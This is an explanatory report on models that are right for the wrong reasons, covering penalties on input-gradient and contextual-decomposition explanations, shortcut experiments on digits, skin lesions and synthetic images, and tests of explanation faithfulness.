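# Using feedback on a model's explanations to stop it being right for the wrong reasons

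## What does it mean to be right for the wrong reasons, and what is rationale feedback?

A machine-learning model is right for the wrong reasons when it reaches correct answers by relying on features that merely correlate with them, or through faulty reasoning. Rationale feedback is meant to correct this during training. In addition to the usual signal about whether an answer is correct, the model gets a signal about why it is correct or about the explanation the model gives.

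In a well-known case from the mid-1990s, a project on healthcare costs compared several learning methods at predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One method produced readable if-then rules, including one that said a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that this was true of the data because hospitals had usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017), in the slides for a talk, adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatic patients the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

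The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived). The project still decided not to use them on patients. Nobody had seen the asthma rule inside a network, but the researchers presumed it was there because the rule learner had found it. They knew several ways to patch that rule, but they worried about what else the networks might have learned. Caruana and colleagues offer pregnancy as a possible example, since pregnant women may also get aggressive treatment.

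Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but a person could find its weight on asthma and change the sign. Caruana and colleagues later used data on 14,199 patients to fit a more accurate kind of readable model, which adds up separate curves for single features and pairs of features. This model again learned the asthma pattern and also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. A doctor can delete or redraw any of those curves. A neural network has no single part that encodes "asthma lowers risk", so it has to be corrected through training.

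### Why the labels do not settle the matter

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the task. Ordinary training does not penalise a network for using one. If every triangle in a set of pictures is red, every square blue and every ellipse green, a network that uses only colour and one that uses only shape will both classify every picture correctly. The training loss compares outputs with labels, so it is equally low for both.

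Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, built datasets of this sort to find out which feature networks pick when several predict the label equally well. They used drawings of simple objects in three classes, varying in colour, scale, shape and orientation. All four features changed together in the training pictures but varied independently in the test pictures. A network that uses only colour scores 100% when graded on colour and about 33% when graded on shape, because with three classes the two agree by chance a third of the time.

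Two of the three architectures relied almost entirely on colour, and the third relied mostly on colour but used the other features a little. The ranking of features barely changed across ten random initialisations. On photographs of faces, where networks could use ethnicity, gender or age, they relied most on ethnicity. Scimeca and colleagues argue that networks tend to learn simple features because far more settings of the weights correspond to a feature with a short description than to a complex one, so training is more likely to land on one of those settings.

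A network that is told to ignore one shortcut may switch to another. When Scimeca and colleagues left colour out of the set of predictive features, the networks relied on scale instead, and on faces they switched from ethnicity to gender.

### Why an ordinary test hides the error

Researchers normally shuffle their data and set part of it aside for testing, so the shortcut predicts the label as well in the test data as it did in training. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that the validation data often contain the same correlation, so using them to choose between models does not rule out the shortcut either. Their examples include a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph and one that recognised wolves by the snow behind them.

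A shifted test, meaning a test set in which the shortcut no longer goes with the label, exposes the error. For example, in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell stars from moons on pictures where stars always sat at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the layout changed, so it had learned location. It could also have fitted the training pictures by using the object's shape or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller).

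This also shows a limit of shifted tests. Randomising the size of the objects would catch a network that counts white pixels but miss one that relies on location. A shifted test only catches shortcuts whose correlation with the label it breaks, so somebody has to suspect them first. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) also warns that a model can do well on shifted data by accident, so a good score doesn't guarantee that the model is right for the right reasons.

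*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017), which gave this line of work its name, has the clearest shifted test for our purposes. (The paper also cites the asthma case as motivation, but gives the predicted outcome as hospital readmission when it was death.) The experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with a small grey square added in a random corner of each image. The shade of the square encoded the digit in the training set but was random in the test set. The network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% on the test, while the same architecture scored 96% on ordinary MNIST. Being right for the wrong reasons is often a matter of degree, and this network had evidently learned something about the digits as well, since guessing would give about 10%.

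With real data, it is harder to tell why a model is right. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* reports on a network that looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospital systems. Its AUC was 0.931 on new scans from the same two systems and 0.815 on scans from a third. A trivial model that ignored the lungs and ranked patients only by how common pneumonia was in their hospital system reached 0.861 on the new scans from the first two systems. Knowing the hospital clearly helped a great deal, and Geirhos and colleagues say the network had learned to identify it, for example from a metal token visible on the scans.

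The fall in AUC does not prove that by itself, since hospitals differ in many ways. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) distinguishes between a correlation existing in the data and the model using it. Even if a researcher can identify the hospital from a model's internal representation, the model may not be relying on that information. Manipulating the suspected cue gives stronger evidence, as in the digit experiment, which changed the relation between shade and digit.

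### What a rationale looks like, and where feedback can act

A rationale explains why an input has its label, and people can supply one in several forms. For the digits, it can be a mask, which is an array the size of the image with a 1 for each pixel that should not matter (those in the grey square) and a 0 for every other pixel. Other masks mark the relevant pixels instead.

For text, the equivalent is a highlight. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a survey of 65 datasets of human explanations, gives the example of a negative film review with the words "extraordinarily horrendous" highlighted. The review also says that the film deserves no more words, which is further evidence that the review is negative, but the highlight leaves this out. Wiegreffe and Marasović note that annotators are usually told to mark enough evidence, not all of it. It would therefore be a mistake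 to treat everything outside a highlight as irrelevant.

Some reasons are not in the input. In a well-known language task, a model must decide whether two sentences can both be true. One pair describes a white race dog running on the track and the same dog running around his yard. The label is "contradiction", and the written explanation is that a race track is not usually in someone's yard. Highlighting words could not express this reason, because neither sentence contains the fact about yards. The example comes from *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), which added written explanations to a dataset of about 569,000 sentence pairs so that models could learn from the explanations and produce their own.

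The remaining form is a series of reasoning steps, such as the chain of thought a language model writes before its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) uses a fact-checking example in which the claim is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. The steps would be that the riots took place in Los Angeles County, that this is the most populous county, and that the evidence therefore supports the claim.

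Training can use feedback based on such rationales in three ways. It can penalise a network whose explanation highlights the grey square. It can change the training inputs, by painting over the square or giving it a random shade, so that the square no longer predicts the label. It can also reward a language model for writing valid reasoning steps or for stating what influenced its answer.

These options rely on explanations to different degrees. Once the square carries no information about the digit, a network gains nothing by using it. Someone still has to discover the square, perhaps with the help of an explanation, but the repair does not depend on that explanation being accurate. Penalizing the explanation does depend on its accuracy, and so does rewarding reasoning text, at least if the aim is to change how the model reaches its answers.

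### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

For images, the explanation that feedback acts on is usually an attribution, a score for each input feature meant to measure how much that feature contributed to the output. One way to get these scores is to delete or cover parts of the input and record how the output changes. Another, which takes less computation, is to use the input gradient. If *x*ᵢ is the brightness of pixel *i* and *ŷ* is the probability the network gives to some digit, the pixel's attribution is the derivative ∂*ŷ*/∂*x*ᵢ, the rate at which the probability changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter. Plotted over the image, the scores form a heat map.

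Attributions of this kind are called post-hoc explanations because a separate procedure computes them after the network has produced its output. A chain of thought differs in form, since the model writes it first and conditions its answer on it, but it can still be inaccurate. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that the claim that a model explains itself by design needs checking like any other.

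Jacovi and Goldberg also insist on distinguishing an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model did. For example, the network of Ross and colleagues classifies one of the digit images, a 7, as a 3 because of the shade of the square in the corner, and the heat map highlights that square. This explanation is faithful because the network did rely on the square, but it is implausible because the shade of a corner square is an absurd reason to call a digit a 3.

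Now suppose someone attaches a text generator to the same network and trains it on explanations that people have written about digits. It might produce the explanation that the image is a 3 because of the curve at the top right. This explanation is plausible but unfaithful, because the network used the grey square to classify the image. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that training such generators on human explanations makes their output plausible but doesn't guarantee that it is faithful.

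To correct a model, people need an explanation that reveals its faulty reasoning, so that they can see the error and a training penalty can target it. An explanation that hid the faulty reasoning behind a plausible account would pass inspection and leave the shortcut in place. People also can't judge whether an explanation is faithful by how much it helps them. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the system and would do better at their task, even though the highlights don't show what the model relied on. How to measure faithfulness is unsettled, and Sun described it as an open validation problem in 2026.

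### The premise

Ross and colleagues assume that if explanations faithfully describe how a model behaves, then constraining them to match what experts know about the task should bring the behaviour closer to that knowledge too. They used input gradients as the explanation and added a term to the training loss that penalises large gradients wherever the mask marks a pixel as irrelevant.

By their standard, a model is "right for the right reasons" if the rules it has learned generalise well and also conform to the knowledge of domain experts. The two usually go together, but they can conflict because experts can be mistaken about what matters. Geirhos and colleagues observe that in medicine one may want a model that improves on human judgement. A penalty based on a mistaken mask would push the network away from a feature it should have used.

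The argument depends mostly on its condition that the explanation is faithful to the model. Ross and colleagues regard input gradients as necessarily faithful because they are a first-order description of the model. That holds only for very small changes to one particular input, and as Ross and colleagues acknowledge, the gradients can be zero far from the decision boundary. A network that assigns very high probability to its answer may show almost no gradient on the grey square and still change its answer if the square goes from dark to light. Some of the experiments that follow test whether the explanations were faithful in the first place, and others test whether they stay faithful once training rewards a model for producing explanations that people approve of.

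## How does penalising a model's attributions change what it learns?

Ross and colleagues train a network on a loss with three terms. Let *y*ₙₖ be 1 if example *n* belongs to class *k* and 0 if it doesn't, let *ŷ*ₙₖ be the probability the network gives to that class, and let the mask entry *A*ₙⱼ be 1 if feature *j* should not matter for example *n*. The loss is

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

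The first term is cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, which grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. The last term is weight decay, a small, standard penalty on the squares of the network's weights θ. The middle term, which is new, adds up the logarithms of all the class probabilities for each example and takes the derivative of that sum with respect to each input feature. It penalises the squares of these derivatives only for the features that the mask marks as irrelevant. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each penalty counts.

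If the mask is all zeros for an example, the middle term has no effect on that example, so people can annotate only part of a dataset. If the mask is all ones, the term penalises the output's sensitivity to every feature equally. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, notes that this is nearly the same as "double backpropagation", which Drucker and Le Cun proposed in 1992 to help networks generalise. A mask that selects only some features gives the model feedback about particular reasons instead of smoothing it in general.

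Ross and colleagues chose to penalise large gradients on irrelevant features rather than reward them on relevant ones, because even a relevant feature may properly have a small gradient far from the decision boundary. Nobody knows in advance how large a relevant feature's gradient should be, whereas zero is an obvious target for a feature that shouldn't matter.

Rewarding attribution on the right features also doesn't reliably stop a network from using the wrong ones. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compared two methods that use GradCAM, an attribution method that makes a coarse heat map from a network's internal image features. On pictures of clothing with a misleading grey square in the corner, ordinary training gave 58.3% test accuracy. Penalising attribution on the square raised this to 78.6%, but rewarding attribution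 on the relevant region left it at 58.2%. On handwritten digits both methods worked, raising accuracy from 78.9% to 97.4% with the penalty and 96.6% with the reward.

λ₁ is hard to set because validation accuracy, the usual guide, may favour a network that uses the shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the cross-entropy and the gradient penalty are about the same size, which in most of their experiments meant a value of 1000. Test accuracy was also highest in this range, and it changed little when λ₁ was off by a factor of ten. If λ₁ is far too large, the labels barely affect training and the network does no better than guessing.

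### A worked example

A two-feature model, with numbers made up for this report, illustrates what the penalty does. It is a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to get a score *z*, and converts the score into the probability *p* = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) that the label is 1. The core feature, which is part of the task, has weight 1, and the shortcut has weight 3. For an example with label 1 in which both features equal 1, the score is 4 and *p* is about 0.982.

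The mask marks the shortcut as irrelevant. With two classes, the sum of the log probabilities is log *p* + log(1 − *p*). Its derivative with respect to the shortcut is (1 − 2*p*) × 3, or about −2.89, and squaring this gives a penalty of about 8.4 before multiplication by λ₁. The cross-entropy is only 0.018, because the answer is correct and confident. Other weights would give the following values for the same example:

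| Core weight | Shortcut weight | *p* | Cross-entropy | Masked gradient | Penalty before λ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.982 | 0.018 | −2.89 | 8.4 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.924 | 0.079 | −1.27 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.599 | 0.513 | −0.06 | 0.004 |
| −3 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |

Training can reduce the penalty by shrinking the shortcut weight, which is the intended effect. Halving that weight cuts the penalty from 8.4 to 1.6. But the penalty also falls when the model becomes less confident, because the factor 1 − 2*p* gets closer to zero. Dividing both weights by ten almost eliminates the penalty, even though the shortcut still counts three times as much as the core feature. At *p* = 0.5 the penalty is zero whatever the weights are. (With ten classes, the same thing happens when the network gives each class 10%.)

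The cross-entropy works against this second route, since it is higher when the model is unsure. The best weights in the table are 4 and 0, which keep the model as confident as before and reduce the penalty to zero. They work only because the core feature predicts the label as well as the shortcut does. If nothing else in the input could replace the shortcut, a strong penalty would force the model to become less confident.

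*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar effect in neural networks, where the explanation penalty often smooths the whole model because reducing attributions everywhere also reduces them on the masked features. Smoothing is one of several ways a model can satisfy the penalty while still relying on the shortcut.

The example also suggests why it helps to differentiate the summed logarithms instead of the probability itself. The derivative of *p* with respect to the shortcut is *p*(1 − *p*) × 3, which is only about 0.05 because the prediction is so confident, so a penalty on it would have little effect. The summed logarithms avoid this problem, but their derivative is zero at *p* = 0.5, where the derivative of *p* is largest. Ross and colleagues say they chose the summed logarithms because, in practice, log probabilities worked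 best and summing over the classes made the results slightly more stable.

### Experiments with planted shortcuts

A smaller penalty doesn't prove that a network has stopped using a shortcut. Accuracy on a shifted test set is better evidence, since it measures the network's behaviour rather than its gradients.

For the digits with a grey square in the corner, Ross and colleagues marked the squares in the mask and trained with the penalty. Accuracy on the shifted test rose from 55% to about 96%, the level for ordinary digits.

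Friedrich and colleagues repeated this with their own setup and got the same result. The gradient penalty raised accuracy on the digits from 78.9% to 98.8%, the same accuracy as training on digits without squares. On the clothing pictures, it raised accuracy from 58.3% to 89.4%, compared with 89.1% from training without squares.

For a test on tabular data, Ross and colleagues combined two datasets, one with four measurements of iris flowers and the other with thirty measurements of breast tumours. Each of the 100 combined examples contained a flower and a tumour, and either was enough to predict the label. The network averaged 92% accuracy on test data with both sets of measurements, but 81% when the flower measurements were removed. After training with a penalty for relying on the flower measurements, it scored almost exactly the same with and without them.

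A third dataset shows that the penalty can determine which of two rules a network learns when both fit the training data equally well. The images were 5 × 5 pixels and belonged to two classes. In one class, the four corner pixels all had the same colour, and the three pixels in the middle of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Every time Ross and colleagues trained a network from a new random start, it learned the corner rule. When the mask marked the corners as irrelevant, the networks learned the top-row rule instead.

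The switch required masks for about 1,000 images, or 5% of the dataset. Ross and colleagues reduced this to 50 by including the annotated images in every batch (the examples the network sees in one training step). With fewer annotations or a weaker penalty, networks often learned a mixture of the two rules.

Masks could also greatly reduce the amount of training data needed. When the penalty covered everything except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 training images, compared with almost 10,000 without a penalty. But penalising only the corners lowered accuracy when there were few images. Ross and colleagues suggest that the top-row rule may be harder to learn, because three pixels can differ in 24 ways while the corners can match in only four. Taking away a shortcut can lower accuracy when data is limited and the remaining rule is harder to learn.

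These are good demonstrations that the penalty can change what a network relies on, but the conditions were about as favourable as possible. The researchers designed the ambiguity themselves, so they knew exactly which features to mark, and the shortcut never overlapped with the features that should have replaced it. Producing the masks also took no human judgement, which is rare in practice.

### Training models to differ when there is no mask

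For cases where nobody knows what the shortcut is, Ross and colleagues propose a method called find-another-explanation, which builds the mask from the gradients of earlier models.

The method starts by training a network normally. For each training example, it marks every feature whose gradient is at least some fraction of the largest one (often 0.67, which typically selected 2–5% of the features). A second network then trains with a penalty on the marked features, so it has to find another way to predict the label. The features with large gradients in the second network are also marked before a third network trains, and so on. The process stops when accuracy drops or the explanations no longer change. An expert then picks the model with the best reasons.

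On the small coloured images, the first network used the corners, the second used the top row, and the third did no better than guessing, as expected with only two rules to find. Ross and colleagues caution that the third network needed such a strong penalty that its accuracy may be misleading. On the digits with grey squares, the second network already matched the accuracy for ordinary digits, even though nobody had marked the squares. But by the last round, some networks had started using the squares again. On a text dataset of newsgroup posts, training accuracy mostly stayed high but test accuracy was unstable.

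The method fails when the first model uses every feature at once. Ross gives the example of points on a plane, with one class in the upper right quadrant and the other in the lower left. Either coordinate alone separates the classes, but an ordinary network draws a diagonal boundary that depends on both. The gradients for both coordinates are then large everywhere, so the mask covers both after one round, and the next network gets a uniform penalty that doesn't favour either coordinate.

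His solution is to train several networks at the same time and penalise the squared cosine of the angle between their input gradients, which is zero when the gradients are at right angles. In the example, one network ends up with a vertical boundary and the other with a horizontal one. In *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification*, Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2018) tested the idea on data with eight features and four rules. Each rule used a different pair of features and was sufficient on its own to classify the data. Logistic regression, decision trees and ordinary neural networks all learned mixtures of the rules, but four networks trained together with the penalty closely recovered the individual rules.

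That experiment assumed that the number of rules was known, and images caused two further problems. Two networks can get perpendicular gradients by using alternate pixels of the same object, though their reasons are then barely different. They can also have large gradients on pixels that never vary in the training data, which affects the similarity score but not the predictions. The workaround was to compress each image into a few numbers and compare gradients with respect to those. Both problems come from treating the gradient as a complete account of what a network relies on.

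*Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to collections of up to 96 models. Its training images were collages of a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a small photograph, each of which predicted the label. In each test, only one of the four still did. All 32 ordinary networks trained from different random starts relied entirely on the digit, scoring 99.7% when it was informative and about 50%, the level of chance, when it wasn't. A collection of 96 models trained with a penalty on the similarity of their gradients included some that used each of the other parts. The best scores were 84.7% on house numbers, 71.7% on clothing and 61.7% on photographs. Networks trained on images where only the tested part predicted the label reached 89.7%, 77.4% and 68.7%, so the penalised models were somewhat less accurate than they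 could have been.

The gains on ordinary photographs were much smaller. In one dataset, the training images showed activities in typical places, such as climbing on rock, and the test images showed the same activities elsewhere, such as climbing on ice. The best of 64 models improved from 64.9% to 67.1%. A plain penalty on the size of the gradients reached 67.0%, so making the models differ may have contributed little to that improvement.

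These figures are for the model that did best on the test set, and nobody could identify that model without the test labels. Teney and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that the training data contain no information about whether the person or the background is the right reason. The approach spares people from annotating training examples, but someone still has to supply that information, for instance with a few examples from a different setting or by inspecting the models.

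### Penalising a whole region at once

Input gradients are only one possible target. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, write the general form as

total loss = task loss + λ × explanation loss

where the explanation loss measures how far the model's explanation is from one that a person has specified. Any explanation method will do as long as training can differentiate through it. The specified explanation can also come from somewhere other than a person looking at each image. For example, *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) guides input gradients using the provenance of synthetic training data.

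Rieger and colleagues chose contextual decomposition, which gives a single score to a group of features. It splits a network's input into the part from the chosen group and the part from everything else, then carries both parts through the layers using rules that keep their sum equal to the network's actual output. The network's raw score for a class is then *g*(*x*) = β(*x*) + γ(*x*), where β is the group's contribution and γ is the remainder. The explanation loss converts the contributions to the scale of probabilities and adds up their absolute differences from their targets, which are zero for groups that should not matter.

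Unlike gradients, β can capture features that matter only in combination. To show this, Rieger and colleagues gave every digit its own colour in the training images and inverted the colours in the test images. An ordinary network scored 0.2%, well below the 10% expected from guessing. A single pixel can show colour but not shape, so they penalised the contributions of single pixels but not those of groups. Accuracy rose to 31.0%, while the gradient penalty left it at 0.2%. As they acknowledge, 31.0% is still a poor result for a problem one could solve by converting the images to grey.

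In the paper's measurements on the digits with grey squares, penalising contextual decomposition scores took 17.1 seconds per pass through the data, against 11.2 for the gradient penalty, and used more memory. It is supposed to need less computation, because a gradient penalty requires the derivative of a derivative, whereas contextual decomposition only needs the usual forward pass through the network. The savings appear when people keep the early layers of a large network fixed and train only the last ones.

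Their main test on real data used 21,654 photographs of skin lesions, of which 2,282 showed cancer. About half of the benign images contained a brightly coloured patch, and none of the cancerous ones did, so a network could learn that a patch means no cancer. Rieger and colleagues located the patches automatically by looking for regions whose colour was far from a typical Caucasian skin tone, and penalised any contribution from them. They reported AUC and F1, a score that combines the share of predicted cancers that are real with the share of real cancers that the network finds. The results on test images without patches were:

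| Training | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary, without the patched images | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Contextual-decomposition penalty | 0.89 | 0.61 |

The improvement over ordinary training is real but small, and discarding the patched images gives most of it. The test was also fairly easy. It removed the shortcut but could not reverse it, because the dataset has no cancers with a patch beside them, which are the cases where relying on patches would do the most harm.

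The gradient penalty's poor result may reflect the setup as much as the method. Memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to use small batches and kept them from searching more widely for good settings. Friedrich and colleagues later tested both penalties on skin lesions and found almost no difference, with 88.1% accuracy for the gradient penalty and 87.9% for contextual decomposition. Neither penalty improved on ordinary training, which scored 88.4%.

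Rieger and colleagues also noticed a shortcut that they had not penalised. Doctors often place a ruler next to a lesion they believe to be cancerous. By a rough count, some sort of measuring tool appeared in 13% of the cancerous images and 5% of the benign ones. Both the ordinary network and the one trained to ignore patches had learned to use this shortcut. The penalty did not discourage it because it applied only inside the mask, which covered the patches.

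In the later comparison, it is hard to tell whether the networks had stopped relying on the patches. Friedrich and colleagues used several methods to score how much attribution fell on the masked region. After training with contextual decomposition, the GradCAM score dropped from 35.2% to 5.4%. But the score from LIME, which covers parts of an image and fits a simple model to the changes in the output, rose from 63.6% to 67.4%.

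## How can anyone tell whether an explanation is faithful?

GradCAM and LIME gave conflicting results about whether Friedrich and colleagues' skin-lesion networks still relied on the coloured patches, and nobody could resolve the conflict by looking at the heat maps. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human judgement as a test of faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also rule out comparing explanations with human-provided labels, since an explanation should account for a model's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

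They also think it is unproductive to ask only whether a method is faithful. Every explanation is an approximation that leaves something out, so a determined researcher will always find inputs on which a method misdescribes the model. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular group of inputs. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering. Researchers measure this in several ways, all of which can mislead.

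### Erasing parts of the input

If a model relied on certain words, deleting them should make it less confident. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets with human highlights, turned this idea into two scores. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted label on the full input *x*, and let *r* be the rationale, meaning the words that the explanation picks out. Then

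comprehensiveness = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*r* alone)

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.90 that a film review is negative. Without the highlighted words the probability falls to 0.30, so comprehensiveness is 0.60. With only the highlighted words it is 0.85, so sufficiency is 0.05. A faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. (Some papers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better.)

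Highlighting the entire review would give a perfect sufficiency score, so the length of the rationale has to be controlled. For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues average the results over rationales containing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. On film reviews, they compared three such methods with random scores. One was attention, the weights a network uses to combine information from different words. They also measured how well each method agreed with the words that people had highlighted:

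| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

LIME had the best faithfulness scores of the three but agreed least with people. On the sentence pairs of e-SNLI, though, it came first for both comprehensiveness and agreement. Since the two rankings can differ, agreement with people can't be used to measure faithfulness.

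Erasure can miss features that the model used. If two sentences in a review condemn the film and either alone would be enough for the model to label the review negative, deleting one barely changes the probability of that label. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such tests assume that the parts of an input contribute independently.

A more serious objection is that erased inputs are unlike anything the model saw in training. The model may lose confidence because text with missing words is unfamiliar, whether or not those words mattered. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. Their network classified photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, with 76.68% accuracy, which dropped to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant colour. But a new network trained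 on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still contained most of the information the task needed, so most of the drop came from the first network's unfamiliarity with such images.

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called remove and retrain. It erases the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest from both the training and test images, then trains a new network and measures how much accuracy drops. By this measure, plain gradients and two other popular methods did no better than a random ranking of the pixels. A few methods that combine the maps from many noisy copies of an image did much better.

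Retraining creates another problem because the new network is not the one that needed explaining. For the digits with a grey square in the corner, an attribution that highlights the square is faithful to the original network. But if someone erases the square and retrains, the new network will learn to read the digits and do nearly as well, which would suggest that the square hardly mattered. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can hide a loss of information in this way, and they try to detect it by erasing different fractions of the pixels. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that the scores have a persistent bias towards blurry maps.

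Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) explain the problem differently in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Erasing the words does cause the drop in a given trained model's confidence. But because the model never learned what to do with erased text, its response depends partly on factors such as its random starting weights, which nobody expects an explanation to reflect. They propose adding a second copy of every example to each training batch, with the same label but only 5% to 50% of the words. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets. The erasure scores apply to the model people actually use only if they trained it this way.

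### Randomising the weights

Some heat maps look much the same whatever the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and comparing the maps before and after. They also compared maps from a network trained on correct labels with maps from one that had memorised randomly shuffled labels. If a method produces the same map for both networks, the map can't show what the network learned about the relation between images and labels.

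Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient, failed, as did its combination with GradCAM. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a picture without using a trained model. These maps had presumably seemed convincing because a crisp outline of a bird looks like a good explanation for the answer "bird".

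The result sometimes depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. After they randomised several blocks of layers, the Integrated Gradients map still showed the shape of the bird, but so many scores had changed sign that their rank correlation with the original scores was about zero.

Passing this test is weak evidence of faithfulness. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that maps of pure noise pass easily, because one noise map doesn't resemble another. Plain gradients are also rather noisy, which may partly explain why they pass.

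A method can also fail the randomisation test for a good reason. Randomising only the top layers leaves the lower ones working as before. If those lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, nothing above them can either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. In Binder and colleagues' erasure test, which replaced regions of the image with a blurred copy, Guided Backpropagation did substantially better than plain gradients, the reverse of their ranking under randomisation. The choice of task matters too, since both methods passed on the tasks designed for *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021).

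For rationale feedback, the randomisation test is most useful for ruling out explanation methods. If a method's map hardly depends on the model's weights, a penalty on that map would provide little signal for updating them.

### Building a model whose reasons are known

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by controlling what a model learns and checking explanations against it. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) did this with small black images that could contain a letter (A or B), a large white box and a small white box. In a simple version, the label depended only on whether the large box was present. In a complex version, it depended on the large box if the small box was present, and on the letter if it wasn't. The researchers tested the network on new images of every combination of objects the rule covered, to confirm that it had learned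 each rule. They then measured how much of the attribution fell on the objects that determined the answer.

With simple rules, most methods put an average of more than half of their attribution on the right object. With complex rules, every method did worse, and none reached the required average overlap of 0.5 between the highlighted area and the correct objects. On the other measure, the share of attribution that fell on the correct objects, a few methods narrowly passed on average but failed on many combinations. Integrated Gradients highlighted nearly every object whichever rule the network was using, so a person looking at the maps couldn't have told the rules apart. Scores fell further when Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums.

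Plain gradients did badly even with simple rules, despite having passed the randomisation tests. This counts against methods that penalise input gradients, though perhaps less than it seems to. At an empty pixel, a gradient measures how the output would change if the pixel became slightly brighter, and such a change could affect the output of a network that detects white boxes. Some of the attribution on the background may therefore have been accurate.

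*GridVQA-X* (Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, tests explanations for models that answer questions about grids of coloured shapes, such as whether there is a red circle to the left of the blue pentagon. Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues trained the same architecture on two versions of the data, one of which allowed a shortcut. In that version, all the red circles were in the right place, so a model could ignore position and just look for red circles. The other version also had red circles in the wrong places.

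The model trained on the first version scored 100% on data of that kind and 49% on the other kind. It still correctly answered every question that didn't involve position, but its accuracy fell to 8% on some questions with two reference objects. These results are strong evidence that it had learned the shortcut.

The explanations barely revealed this. MultiViz, one of the methods tested, put about 44% of its attribution on the relevant objects for both models. MultiSHAP put 61.6% there for the model that used position and 68.9% for the one that used the shortcut, so anyone who chose the model with the higher score would have chosen the wrong one. These figures may understate how much the maps differ. Both models need the red circles but only one needs the pentagon, so attribution could move from the pentagon to the circles without changing the combined score for the relevant objects.

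Such tests cover only the rules that somebody thought to build, and they use pictures much simpler than real ones. Kim and colleagues regard their results as a rough, optimistic upper bound on how well the methods would work in practice.

### Predicting the answer when the input changes

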